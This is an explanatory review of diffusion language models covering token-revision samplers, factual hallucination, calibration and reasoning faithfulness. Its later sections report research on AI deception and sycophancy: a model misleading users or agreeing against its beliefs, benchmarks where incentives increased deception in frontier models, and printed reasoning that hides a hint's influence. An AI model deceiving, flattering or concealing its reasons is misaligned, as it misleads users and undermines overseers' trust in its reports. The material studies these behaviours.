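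In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA in the standard way and then ran it with a sampler that lets the model rewrite filled positions. The model failed to correct its errors, but the same sampler worked with a model they had trained to make corrections.

Uniform-noise models such as DiffusionGemma do get this practice, although DiffusionGemma still revises sparingly.

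Most of the methods below score the filled tokens, blank out the worst ones and predict them again. They differ mainly in where the score comes from.

### Reopening tokens at random

ReMDM, the sampler introduced in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, needs neither retraining nor, in its basic form, a score. At each step, it blanks every filled position with probability σ. To stay on schedule, it has to fill blanks faster than a plain sampler would. If α is the share of positions filled now and α′ the share due after the step, ReMDM fills each blank with probability

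(α′ − (1 − σ)α) / (1 − α).

Suppose 50 of 100 positions are filled and 60 should be filled after the next step. A plain sampler fills 10 of the 50 blanks. With σ = 0.1, ReMDM turns about 5 filled positions back into blanks and fills about 15 others.

Reopening tokens can repair mixed phrases like "New Angeles". For example, if the model has combined "They sell" and "She sells" into "She sell", the sampler can later reopen "sell", and the model can use "She" to predict "sells". ReMDM is just as likely to reopen a correct word as a wrong one, and it relies on the surrounding text to restore the correct word or supply an equally good one. One variant therefore writes a reasonable draft before it starts reopening tokens.

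Replacing tokens helps a lot when small models generate web text without a prompt. MAUVE measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human text. In a comparison by Schiff and colleagues, ReMDM raised the MAUVE score from 0.04 to 0.40 with 1,024 steps, while an autoregressive model scored 0.76.

The results on LLaDA are mixed. Schiff and colleagues found that ReMDM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83.4% to 83.9% but lowered it on HumanEval from 45.7% to 43.9%. In *Don't Settle Too Early*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain on GSM8K, from 78.3% to 81.4%, and again a small loss on HumanEval. On a LLaDA model that Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, ReMDM lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, although other settings made the losses smaller.

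### Scoring each token

PRISM, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, developed, looks for the tokens most likely to be wrong. Let y be the text so far, yᵢ the token at position i, and xᵢ the token that belongs there. The score is

gᵢ(y) = p(xᵢ = yᵢ | y with position i masked).

A token's score is how likely the model would be to write that token again if it were hidden. For example, a model might answer "What is 3 + 4?" with "3 + 4 = 8". The scores below are invented.

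| Token | Reply with the token covered | Likeliest token | Score of the token in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | □ + 4 = 8 | 3, which is in the question | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 + □ = 8 | 4, which is in the question | 0.90 |
| 8 | 3 + 4 = □ | 7 | 0.01 |

The sampler turns the 8 in 3 + 4 = 8 back into a blank, and the model fills it with 7. Without the question, all three digits would score low, because 4 + 4 = 8 and 3 + 5 = 8 are also correct sums. A low score indicates that tokens conflict, but identifying the wrong one requires the rest of the context.

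Calculating every score this way would take one pass per filled token. PRISM instead adds a small output layer that estimates all the scores in the same pass that predicts the blanks. To train it, Kim and colleagues blank out parts of real texts, let the model fill some of the blanks, and label each new token 1 if it matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. Many originals are compatible with the same partly filled text, so a token's average label across them is the probability that it is right given the rest of the text, which is gᵢ.

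On a Sudoku board with three wrong digits, PRISM gave low scores to the wrong digits and scores of nearly 0.99 to most of the others. A variant of ReMDM uses the confidence the model had when it wrote each digit, which can be out of date once the rest of the board has changed.

Kim and colleagues also applied PRISM to LLaDA for programming. Training took about 30 hours on 12 processors, and generation needs no extra passes.

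| Benchmark | Steps | No correction | Random reopening (ReMDM) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 256 | 25.6% | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| HumanEval | 512 | 34.1% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| HumanEval | 1,024 | 36.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% |
| MBPP | 256 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| MBPP | 512 | 27.8% | 28.5% | 29.1% |
| MBPP | 1,024 | 31.9% | 32.9% | 32.3% |

With 1,024 steps, choosing which tokens to reopen at random worked about as well as using PRISM's learned score. PRISM did better with fewer steps, when the sampler has no steps to spare for reopening good tokens.

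The score can also guide a different model. When Kim and colleagues used the PRISM-trained model only to find errors and an unmodified LLaDA to write the code, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 23.2% to 34.1%.

Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *NAVIRA* that PRISM, which uses a single pass, predicts new tokens while the suspect ones are still in its input, so a wrong word can influence the text meant to repair it. NAVIRA scores the tokens in one pass, blanks out the suspects, and predicts in a second pass. This doubles the computation for each step.

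### Training on wrong tokens

ProSeCo, a method by Schiff and colleagues, trains the network to propose replacements directly. In each training step, the network fills all the blanks in a partly masked text with its most likely tokens. It then receives the completed draft, including any mistakes, and is trained to predict the original token at every position. During generation, the sampler periodically pauses to complete a draft, runs the network on it a few times to revise it, and copies the revisions into the positions that were filled before the pause.

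Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA's base version in this way and compared it with one they had fine-tuned normally on the same data. They also ran the ProSeCo model without its correction steps, which separates the effect of training from that of correction:

| Benchmark | Standard training | ProSeCo training, no correction | ProSeCo training and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
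| MATH | 46.6% | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| HumanEval | 58.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| MBPP | 56.9% | 57.4% | 69.3% |

On three of the four benchmarks, most of the gain was present before the model replaced any tokens. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the training makes the model better at continuing from its own imperfect text. Correction added 0.8 points on GSM8K and about 3 on MATH and HumanEval. On MBPP, the fourth benchmark, it accounted for nearly the whole gain.

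ProSeCo needs two passes per training step instead of one, but the standard model still scored lower when given twice as many training steps. The last column comes from a setting that uses extra passes for correction. A faster setting writes four to eight tokens per step and corrects after every second step, with up to four passes each time. At eight tokens per step, it needs at most six passes to write and correct 16 tokens, while a model that writes one token at a time needs 16 passes. Schiff and colleagues found that faster settings like this matched or beat the standard model's best accuracy with a quarter to half as many passes.

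*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCDD, which teaches a model self-correction during pretraining. The model trains on text in which some tokens are blanked and others are replaced with random wrong ones. During generation, it overwrites tokens without blanking them first. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes correction up to twice as efficient, because it takes one step instead of two.

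In a test of SCDD, 5 to 50 tokens in real web texts were replaced with random ones, and the model then ran a single denoising step. It changed nearly all the random tokens and restored the original token in 64% to 69% of cases. With 50 wrong tokens, perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, fell from 154.8 to 25.5. With only 5, it rose from 22.0 to 23.8, so the step made nearly clean texts slightly less fluent, either by replacing wrong tokens poorly or by changing tokens that were fine.

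Random tokens are also easy to spot. A model's own mistakes tend to be plausible, which is why Schiff and colleagues train on them. In their tests, a LLaDA model fine-tuned on blanks and random tokens did better than the standard one on three of four benchmarks, but worse than ProSeCo on all four.

### Learning when to reopen

Huang and colleagues' model, RemeDi, has a second stack of network layers that gives every position, blank or filled, a confidence score. At each step, the sampler ranks all positions by this score and keeps the highest, and the number it keeps grows with each step. Any token below the cutoff becomes blank again.

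The score is first trained on texts that contain random wrong tokens. Reinforcement learning then rewards whole runs, and for mathematics and code the reward depends on whether the final result is correct. Reopening a token can therefore be rewarded when it leads to a correct answer, even if the old token fitted its surroundings well.

RemeDi scored 89.1% on GSM8K and 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 78.3% and 45.7% for LLaDA, but much of that difference comes from additional training data. When Huang and colleagues gave two copies of one model the same data, with and without training in reopening tokens, the gains were far smaller:

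- GSM8K: 83.1% to 83.6%
- MATH-500: 40.1% to 42.7%
- HumanEval: 48.2% to 50.0%
- MBPP: 43.4% to 44.0%

In a separate comparison on GSM8K, reinforcement learning with reopening reached 83.3% after 200 training steps, and a similar method without it reached 82.4%.

RemeDi revises more when problems are harder. On MATH-500, it reopened about 9 tokens per block of 32 at the easiest level and 14 at the hardest. Despite the extra revision, accuracy fell from 86% to 19% over the same range.

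### Overwriting or reopening

LLaDA2.1 uses two probability thresholds. It fills a blank when the most likely token there exceeds the first, and overwrites an existing token when a different token exceeds the second. Like SCDD, it learned this by training on text with blanks and random wrong tokens.

Bie and colleagues use editing largely to gain speed. They noticed that after an error, diffusion models become less confident and write fewer tokens per pass. With editing, they could lower the first threshold and let the model repair the extra mistakes later. Across 33 benchmarks, the 100-billion-parameter version averaged 72.3% while writing 5.9 tokens per pass, and a more cautious setting averaged 73.5% with 3.6 tokens per pass. Its predecessor, LLaDA2.0, averaged 72.4% with 3.1. The new model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so these differences don't isolate the effect of editing.

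*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) describes two ways overwriting goes wrong. The first is that a wrong token can stay in place because no single alternative is likely enough to replace it. Given "He felt very purple", the smaller LLaDA2.1 model assigns "purple" a probability of only 0.00002. The rest is spread across alternatives such as "sad" (0.12) and "happy" (0.11), none of which exceeds the editing threshold of 0.5, so "purple" stays. The second is that the model can overwrite a correct token too early. On a question whose answer was 857, it had written the 8 but not yet the 5 and the 7 when it replaced the 8 with a 6, to which it gave a probability of 0.64. Its final answer was 657.

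Yao's alternative is to blank out any token whose own probability falls below 0.3 and let the model fill the position later. In the second example, the model left the position blank until the 5 and the 7 were in place, then gave the 8 a probability of 0.94. The rule would reopen "sad" as well as "purple", since 0.12 is also below the threshold. Limiting each position to one reopening prevents an endless loop.

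Yao tested the change on 12 benchmarks without retraining the model. Accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school mathematics problems, rose from 82.3% to 88.3%. Scores rose by 1.1 points on an instruction-following test, fell by 3 points on a programming benchmark, and changed by less than half a point on the other nine. The CMATH gain may overstate the method's benefit, because Yao chose the settings using 100 of its problems. On those problems, the model reopened about 69 tokens per reply, with replies averaging 334 tokens, while the original method made about 12 edits per reply.

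### A token that fits can still be wrong

Except for RemeDi's reinforcement learning, these methods treat a token as an error when it doesn't fit the text around it, or when it differs from the original token in a training text. Neither is the same as being false. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's score can't fully capture errors that run through a whole text, such as reasoning errors.

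The arithmetic example shows why. Suppose the reply is now "3 + 4 = 8, so the total is 8. Answer: 8". Assume that the sum alone makes 7 ninety-nine times as likely as 8 in the first blank, but that each other 8 in the reply makes 8 twenty times as likely relative to 7. With k other copies of the wrong answer, the odds of 8 against 7 are

20ᵏ / 99.

The wrong digit's score is 0.01 with no other copies, 0.17 with one and 0.80 with two. The sum hasn't changed, but the copies make the error look correct. To repair it, the sampler would have to reopen all three digits together, but their high scores would not trigger this. Random reopening with σ = 0.1 would reopen all three together about once in 1,000 steps.

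Masked models that fill in a wrong answer before the reasoning are prone to writing reasoning that supports that answer. Once the text is complete, the wrong answer may score well because of that reasoning.

Yao's own demonstration shows the same problem with facts. Given "I went to France and visited the □ Tower", LLaDA2.1 predicted "Eiffel" with a probability of 0.97. With "Japan" in place of "France", it predicted "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.91. Yao counts this as a wrong word causing an error in a nearby word, which is correct if the trip was to France. But "I went to Japan and visited the Tokyo Tower" is coherent, so nothing in the sentence shows that the traveller went somewhere else. An unrelated word, "banana", did less harm, because the model still preferred "Eiffel", with a probability of 0.33.

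Fomenko and colleagues note that PRISM can also give low scores to valid tokens that are rare or specific to their context. An unusual surname or an unexpected but accurate figure may therefore score low. The score comes from patterns in training text, so a misconception that many texts repeat could easily score high.

RemeDi's training addresses part of this problem because a coherent but wrong solution receives no reward. The rewards apply only during training, and outside mathematics and code they come from another model that scores the reply. When RemeDi answers a new question, it has no answer key and must evaluate its tokens using the text and what it has learned.

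### Gains in fluency and gains in reasoning

Much of the evidence for token replacement concerns fluency, which these methods can improve without making a text more accurate. They can also improve a fluency score while making the text worse. Fomenko and colleagues compared PRISM with a version of NAVIRA that always reopens the lowest-scoring tokens, using a 170-million-parameter model and 1,024 passes for each. Perplexity was 7.6 with PRISM and 1.9 with NAVIRA, but NAVIRA's tokens were much less varied, and repetitive text gets a low perplexity because it is easy to predict. A language model acting as judge gave NAVIRA's text an average rating of 2.8 out of 10, compared with 3.1 for PRISM's. A version of NAVIRA that chose tokens partly at random had a higher perplexity than the first version but earned a rating of 3.7.

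Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to judge texts that SCDD and an earlier model had restored from heavy corruption. With 1,024 steps, SCDD won 61% of the comparisons. Its factuality ratings averaged 2.2 out of 10, compared with 2.1 for the earlier model.

Checking whether a token fits its context is more useful for finding errors in programs, because a missing bracket, for example, doesn't fit the code around it. On HumanEval, PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors. It would have much less to detect in a program that runs but solves the wrong problem.

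Yao's error analysis most clearly separates surface errors from reasoning errors. The original LLaDA2.1 made 194 mistakes on CMATH. In 155 of them, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but garbled it at the end, for instance by writing 188 instead of 18.

| Type of error on CMATH | Overwriting | Reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, garbled answer | 155 | 91 |
| Wrong reasoning | 39 | 38 |

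Nearly all of the gain came from fixing garbled answers. These errors still give the user a wrong number, but many of them come from how the model writes.

In the same data, reopening fixed 104 of the 194 wrong answers (54%) and spoiled 39 of the 904 right ones (4%). By the formula for self-correction given earlier, correction at these rates would raise a model's accuracy if it started below about 93%. Above that, it would spoil more answers than it fixed.

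ProSeCo offers the best evidence that correction helps in mathematics, because it raised the same trained model's accuracy on MATH by 3.1 points. But a benchmark score doesn't show whether the model repaired an argument or a garbled number. A breakdown like Yao's would help distinguish these two kinds of repair.

### Replacing tokens or writing more

Bie and colleagues note that autoregressive models can correct themselves through longer reasoning, but they don't compare this with token replacement at equal computation. Neither do the other studies. Fomenko and colleagues match the number of passes, but only between diffusion methods.

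Comparisons with autoregressive models of similar size are a poor way to measure how much correction helps. ProSeCo beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three of four benchmarks, but it had been trained on solutions written by GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. Standard training on those solutions was enough for LLaDA to beat Llama on GSM8K, by 88.9% to 81.1%.

"Equal computation" also needs a definition. For example, an autoregressive model that writes a 50-token correction makes 50 sequential passes, each processing one new position. A diffusion model that revises a 256-position canvas in four passes processes 1,024 positions in total. If the networks are the same size, the diffusion model does about 20 times as much calculation per correction, but in far fewer sequential steps. Either method could look more efficient, depending on whether a study counts arithmetic or time.

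A fairer test would use one set of weights that can generate text both ways, as DiffusionGemma and the Nemotron models can. Researchers could give each method the same problems and amount of compute, then count the reasoning errors it fixes and the correct steps it makes wrong.

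## False statements, confidence and lying

People call a model honest when it states what is true, when its confidence matches how often it is right, or when it states what it represents as true. Only the last of these is honesty in the strict sense, and only a failure of the last is a lie. A model can pass one test and fail another, as in these invented answers to a question about the capital of Australia:

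| What the model represents as true | What it answers | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney, to agree with the user | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra, to mislead the user | Yes | No |

Judging whether a model's confidence is accurate requires many answers. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% right has accurate confidence, although 40 of every 100 answers are false. If it got every answer right at the same 60% confidence, it would be truthful but underconfident.

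The text of a false statement doesn't show which kind of failure produced it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned in training to agree with users, or it may have a goal that the user's false belief would advance. They count all three as deception because they define deception by its effect on the reader. Under the stricter definition, the first case is an honest mistake.

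To identify a lie, researchers need separate evidence of what the model represents as true. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for it in how a model's answers vary across settings. It classifies answers that are always wrong as hallucination, answers that vary unsystematically as guessing, and answers that change with the context as deception. The snowballing experiment gives weaker evidence. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session, but that doesn't show that it represented them as false when it wrote them.

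### False statements

The main comparison of how often the two families state falsehoods is by Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*. They paired LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, an autoregressive model of similar size and architecture, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream started from. All four were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The models faced three tasks:

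- 5,000 short factual questions based on Wikipedia
- 250 requests for long answers, which a Gemini model split into separate claims and checked against Wikipedia
- questions about invented species and medicines, which a model should decline to describe

| Measure | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions declined | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions answered | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
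| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Claims in long answers that Wikipedia supports | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

Within each pair, the diffusion model had less factual knowledge and accepted more invented names, but it didn't always state more falsehoods. Dream gave false answers to about 68% of all the short questions, compared with 73% for Qwen, because Dream declined more of them.

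Guo and Tan also varied the number of denoising steps for the long answers from 128 to 1,024. LLaDA's score, which combines the accuracy of its claims with how many it made, stayed at about 0.27, while Dream's improved with each increase. Guo and Tan attribute the difference to order, because in their sample runs LLaDA wrote almost from left to right while Dream filled in later words early. Li and colleagues and Yeom and colleagues both measured the opposite tendency in these two models, though under different settings. Writing 1,024 tokens in 128 steps requires eight tokens per step on average. Dream may have improved for the simpler reason that more steps mean fewer tokens written at once that can clash with one another, though this wouldn't explain why LLaDA didn't improve.

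Some of the diffusion models' faulty outputs had broken down as text. Guo and Tan describe three kinds of breakdown:

| Failure | Example | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The model agrees to describe a medicine, then stops | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising | The answer dissolves into repeated fragments such as "0.0.0.0" | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | An answer about a mushroom turns into a lesson on the area of a triangle | 38% | 58% |

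The percentages come from 200 outputs that had already gone wrong, and one output could show several failures, so they don't measure how common breakdowns are overall. A reader would notice most of these breakdowns. *TRE* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations in diffusion models, describes a more dangerous kind of error, which is fluent and self-consistent but unsupported by facts.

### How much of the gap comes from diffusion

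Several features of this comparison make it hard to attribute the results to diffusion itself. LLaDA and LLaMA-3 were trained on different text, and LLaDA's may have contained fewer of the facts. Dream started from Qwen's weights, but its later training changed them and may have erased some knowledge. Guo and Tan also had the models write in a single block of up to 1,024 positions, which they acknowledge is longer than the models' training prepared them for. That could explain some of the breakdowns. Guo and Tan suggest that the models hallucinated partly because they couldn't change a wrong token once it was written, but didn't test a sampler that allows this.

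Their results for instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, are much less consistent:

| Autoregressive model | Diffusion model | Wrong answers, as a share of questions answered | Invented names treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | 81.2% against 94.8% | 96.3% against 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B | 86.9% against 93.1% | 79.6% against 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fast-dLLM v2 | 86.9% against 91.2% | 79.6% against 78.6% |
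| Ling-mini-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-mini | 90.6% against 89.9% | 80.2% against 39.3% |

On short questions, the gap was smallest in the last two pairs, where the diffusion model was built from the tuned autoregressive model it is paired with. On invented names, the diffusion model did better in every pair, but not necessarily because it detected gaps in its knowledge. Dream often refused to discuss medicines at all. LLaDA2.0-mini relied on stock phrases, and 564 of its 1,215 refusals began with "As of now, there is no".

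In a later study, *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) used the settings that each diffusion model's developers recommend, including blocks of 32 tokens for LLaDA, and still found a large gap in factual recall. They asked instruction-tuned models 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA. LLaDA got 18.5% right and LLaMA-3 54.5%, while Dream got 22.0% and Qwen 40.0%. But on multiple-choice science questions, LLaDA scored 86.0% and LLaMA-3 84.0%. The researchers attribute Dream's trivia errors to gaps in its knowledge. Its answers were fluent but contained wrong facts, such as the wrong star sign for a celebrity.

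There is little evidence on whether reopening tokens makes answers more factual. In *OSCAR*, Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA and Dream write each answer eight times, filling positions in a different random order each time. They then reopened the positions where the versions differed most, gave the model a relevant Wikipedia passage and had it refill them. For LLaDA, this raised the average overlap with the correct answers by 6.1 points. The passage may account for much of the gain, and no autoregressive model received the same help.

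DiffusionGemma, which can reopen tokens without such additions, did about as well as its autoregressive counterpart, Gemma 4. Asaria and colleagues report that it answered 93% to 96% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 96.7% for Gemma 4. There were about 30 questions, so the gap is roughly one answer. The questions were also too easy to be a good test of hallucination.

Models that describe images provide a more direct test of order. Dimple, a diffusion model of this kind, can write in its usual order or from left to right with the same weights. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that 19.6% of the objects Dimple mentioned were absent from the picture when it wrote in its usual order, compared with 16.2% when it wrote from left to right. Its rate of language errors also fell, from 13.8% to 2.0%. But another diffusion model, Dream-VL,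 mentioned fewer absent objects than any of the autoregressive models tested, so diffusion doesn't always make such errors more common.

### What confidence can predict

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence q, a share q is correct:

P(correct | confidence = q) = q.

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error of zero.

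A different measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the expected AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a model's right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

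*CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish its successes from its failures. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A model that gives 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 but is badly overconfident whenever it is wrong.

Asaria and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma's certainty when it accepts tokens predicts a correct answer. They averaged the entropy of the accepted tokens in each reply and counted low entropy as high confidence:

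| Task | Accuracy | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy in the most, middle and least certain thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 76% | 0.749 (0.602 to 0.879) | 100%, 67%, 62% |
| Factual recall | 91% | 0.471 (0.383 to 0.544) | 88%, 94%, 91% |

DiffusionGemma's certainty helped identify wrong answers in mathematics but did no better than chance in factual recall. The factual recall result rests on nine wrong replies, which could come from as few as two questions because the model answered each one five times. That is too little evidence to conclude that its certainty never predicts factual accuracy. The study didn't measure the same signal in Gemma 4, so it can't show whether diffusion makes confidence more or less informative.

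The TriviaQA test by Yadav and colleagues has many more errors and an autoregressive comparison:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 18.5% | 99.9% | 0.617 |
| LLaMA-3 | 54.5% | 83.7% | 0.627 |
| Dream | 22.0% | 99.0% | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 | 40.0% | 85.2% | 0.681 |

The diffusion models were far more overconfident than the autoregressive models, but their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers measured it. They scored each token from a diffusion model using the whole finished reply as context, but used only the preceding text for an autoregressive model. A wrong name is easier to predict when the rest of the reply already fits it.

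In *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026), the same researchers then tested how misspelled questions affect confidence. Swapping letters in 400 mathematics problems lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence only from 98.8% to 98.2%. They suggest that the model interprets a misspelled question as a different but coherent problem and solves it consistently. Its confidence would then reflect how well the answer fits together, even if the answer is wrong. Correction methods that look for tokens that don't fit have the same weakness, since they can miss errors in a coherent answer.

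| Model | AUROC, clean questions | AUROC, misspelled questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| Dream | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.624 | 0.612 |

Yadav and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that misspellings damage this ranking more in diffusion models. LLaMA-3 had the largest drop, and the average gap between the two families was about the same with clean questions (0.068) as with misspelled ones (0.063). In their earlier study, LLaDA did better than LLaMA-3 on mathematics (0.681 to 0.527), so the comparison seems to depend heavily on the setup.

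They also found that LLaDA is overconfident partly because its probabilities are too extreme. Flattening them cut the calibration error on misspelled questions from 0.610 to 0.133, but the AUROC stayed at 0.575 because the answers' ranking by confidence didn't change. A probe raised the AUROC to 0.665, so the network contained information about its errors that its confidence didn't reflect. The same was true of LLaMA-3, where a probe raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721. For LLaDA, the probe helped on only five of eleven benchmarks.

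This gap between internal information and confidence isn't lying, because a token's probability isn't a statement to the user. None of these studies asked a diffusion model to say how sure it was. But overconfidence can affect the text a diffusion model produces, because the sampler uses confidence to choose which tokens to commit. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) averages the predictions of several slightly altered copies of the model to make that choice more reliable. They report that this lowers calibration error without reducing accuracy.

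### Reasoning before an honest choice

Reasoning before answering seems to make autoregressive models favour honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and the user would miss out on a raise by correcting the mistake. The model had to recommend option A or B, one honest and one deceptive. The researchers measured the probability of each letter either immediately or after the model had reasoned for a set number of sentences (1 to 64).

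Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely across the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but the amount made little difference. The models were making recommendations to a user, so these results don't show whether a model would itself lie under similar pressure.

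The arguments in the reasoning don't fully explain the effect. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning of a Gemma model, cut off before it revealed the choice, and asked it to predict the recommendation. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest and 53% when it was deceptive, which is close to chance. Deceptive choices were also less stable, changing more often when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled the reasoning again or added noise to the model's activations. Yuan and colleagues propose that as the model reasons, it moves through many internal states and tends to settle on the more stable, honest answer.

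If so, a diffusion model that commits to its answer before writing its reasoning might lose this benefit. The dilemmas resemble the multiple-choice test by Yeom and colleagues, in which LLaDA and Dream filled a reserved answer blank almost immediately, before written reasoning could change the choice.

There are also reasons to doubt the inference. Yuan and colleagues found that asking a model to reason can shift it towards honesty before it has written any reasoning, and a diffusion model could get that benefit too. If the benefit comes from movement between internal states, repeated denoising passes might have a similar effect. DiffusionGemma's thinking mode also largely keeps the usual order of reasoning before answer.

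No published study appears to have tested this in a diffusion model. Researchers could test it by giving LLaDA the same dilemmas with a blank reserved for the letter. As in the test by Yeom and colleagues, one condition would delay the answer and another would delay a reasoning token. If delaying the answer produced more honest recommendations than delaying the reasoning token, early commitment would be the likely cause.

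### Missing tests of lying

Tests of sycophancy and deception also seem to be missing for diffusion models. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a broad trustworthiness benchmark for these models, but it covers safety, privacy and fairness. *DecepEval* (2026) shows what a deception test could look like. It has 1,532 tasks in 28 professional settings. Each task has a neutral version and one that gives the model a reason to deceive, such as pressure or an incentive. Comparing the two helps separate deception from inability, since a model that can't do a task should fail both versions. The inducements increased deception in the nine frontier models tested.

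Such a test would have to control for training after the base-model stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. Comparing base models, as the main comparison in *Lost in Diffusion* does, would therefore miss most of this behaviour. Comparing two finished models could confuse the effects of order with those of training. Testing DiffusionGemma in both writing orders would avoid both problems.

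## Whether the printed reasoning produced the answer

Printed reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers usually test whether the reasoning produced the answer by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. Generation order alone can be misleading. The reasoning an autoregressive model writes before its answer may not have produced that answer, and the reasoning a diffusion model fills in above an answer it has already fixed may be more than a justification.

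*LIFT* (2025), which describes a way of training models to be more faithful, scores each reasoning step by this test. If q is the question, r the reasoning, a the answer and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the reasoning with step i altered, the score is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾).

If altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02, which means the step had little effect on the answer.

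### Faithfulness, logic and timing

A model that has memorised that 91 isn't prime might print "91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime". This is a valid proof, but the model would have given the same answer without it. Suppose another model miscalculates 7 × 13 as 93, finds no other factors and answers that 91 is prime. Its reasoning is wrong but faithful, because the error caused the answer.

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes timing from both logic and causation. Timing concerns whether a model keeps writing after it could have given its answer. A model that could answer after the second of ten steps may still have needed those first two steps.

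Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, with no shortcut from P to A. They set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer to what the reasoning already contains, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
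- Necessity: altering the reasoning changes the answer.

If a prompt mentions that a professor guessed 42, and the model adopts 42 without mentioning the professor, its printed reasoning is incomplete. You can't tell from a transcript alone whether a model needed its printed reasoning to reach the answer. To find out, someone has to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

How often a model acknowledges a hint can be a misleading measure of how much its answers depend on its printed reasoning. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the reasoning shifted Qwen's answers less than the DeepSeek model's, the opposite of what the acknowledgment rates would suggest.

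### Answers settled early in left-to-right models

An autoregressive model's input includes its reasoning when it answers, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the input also includes the question, and the model can answer from the question alone.

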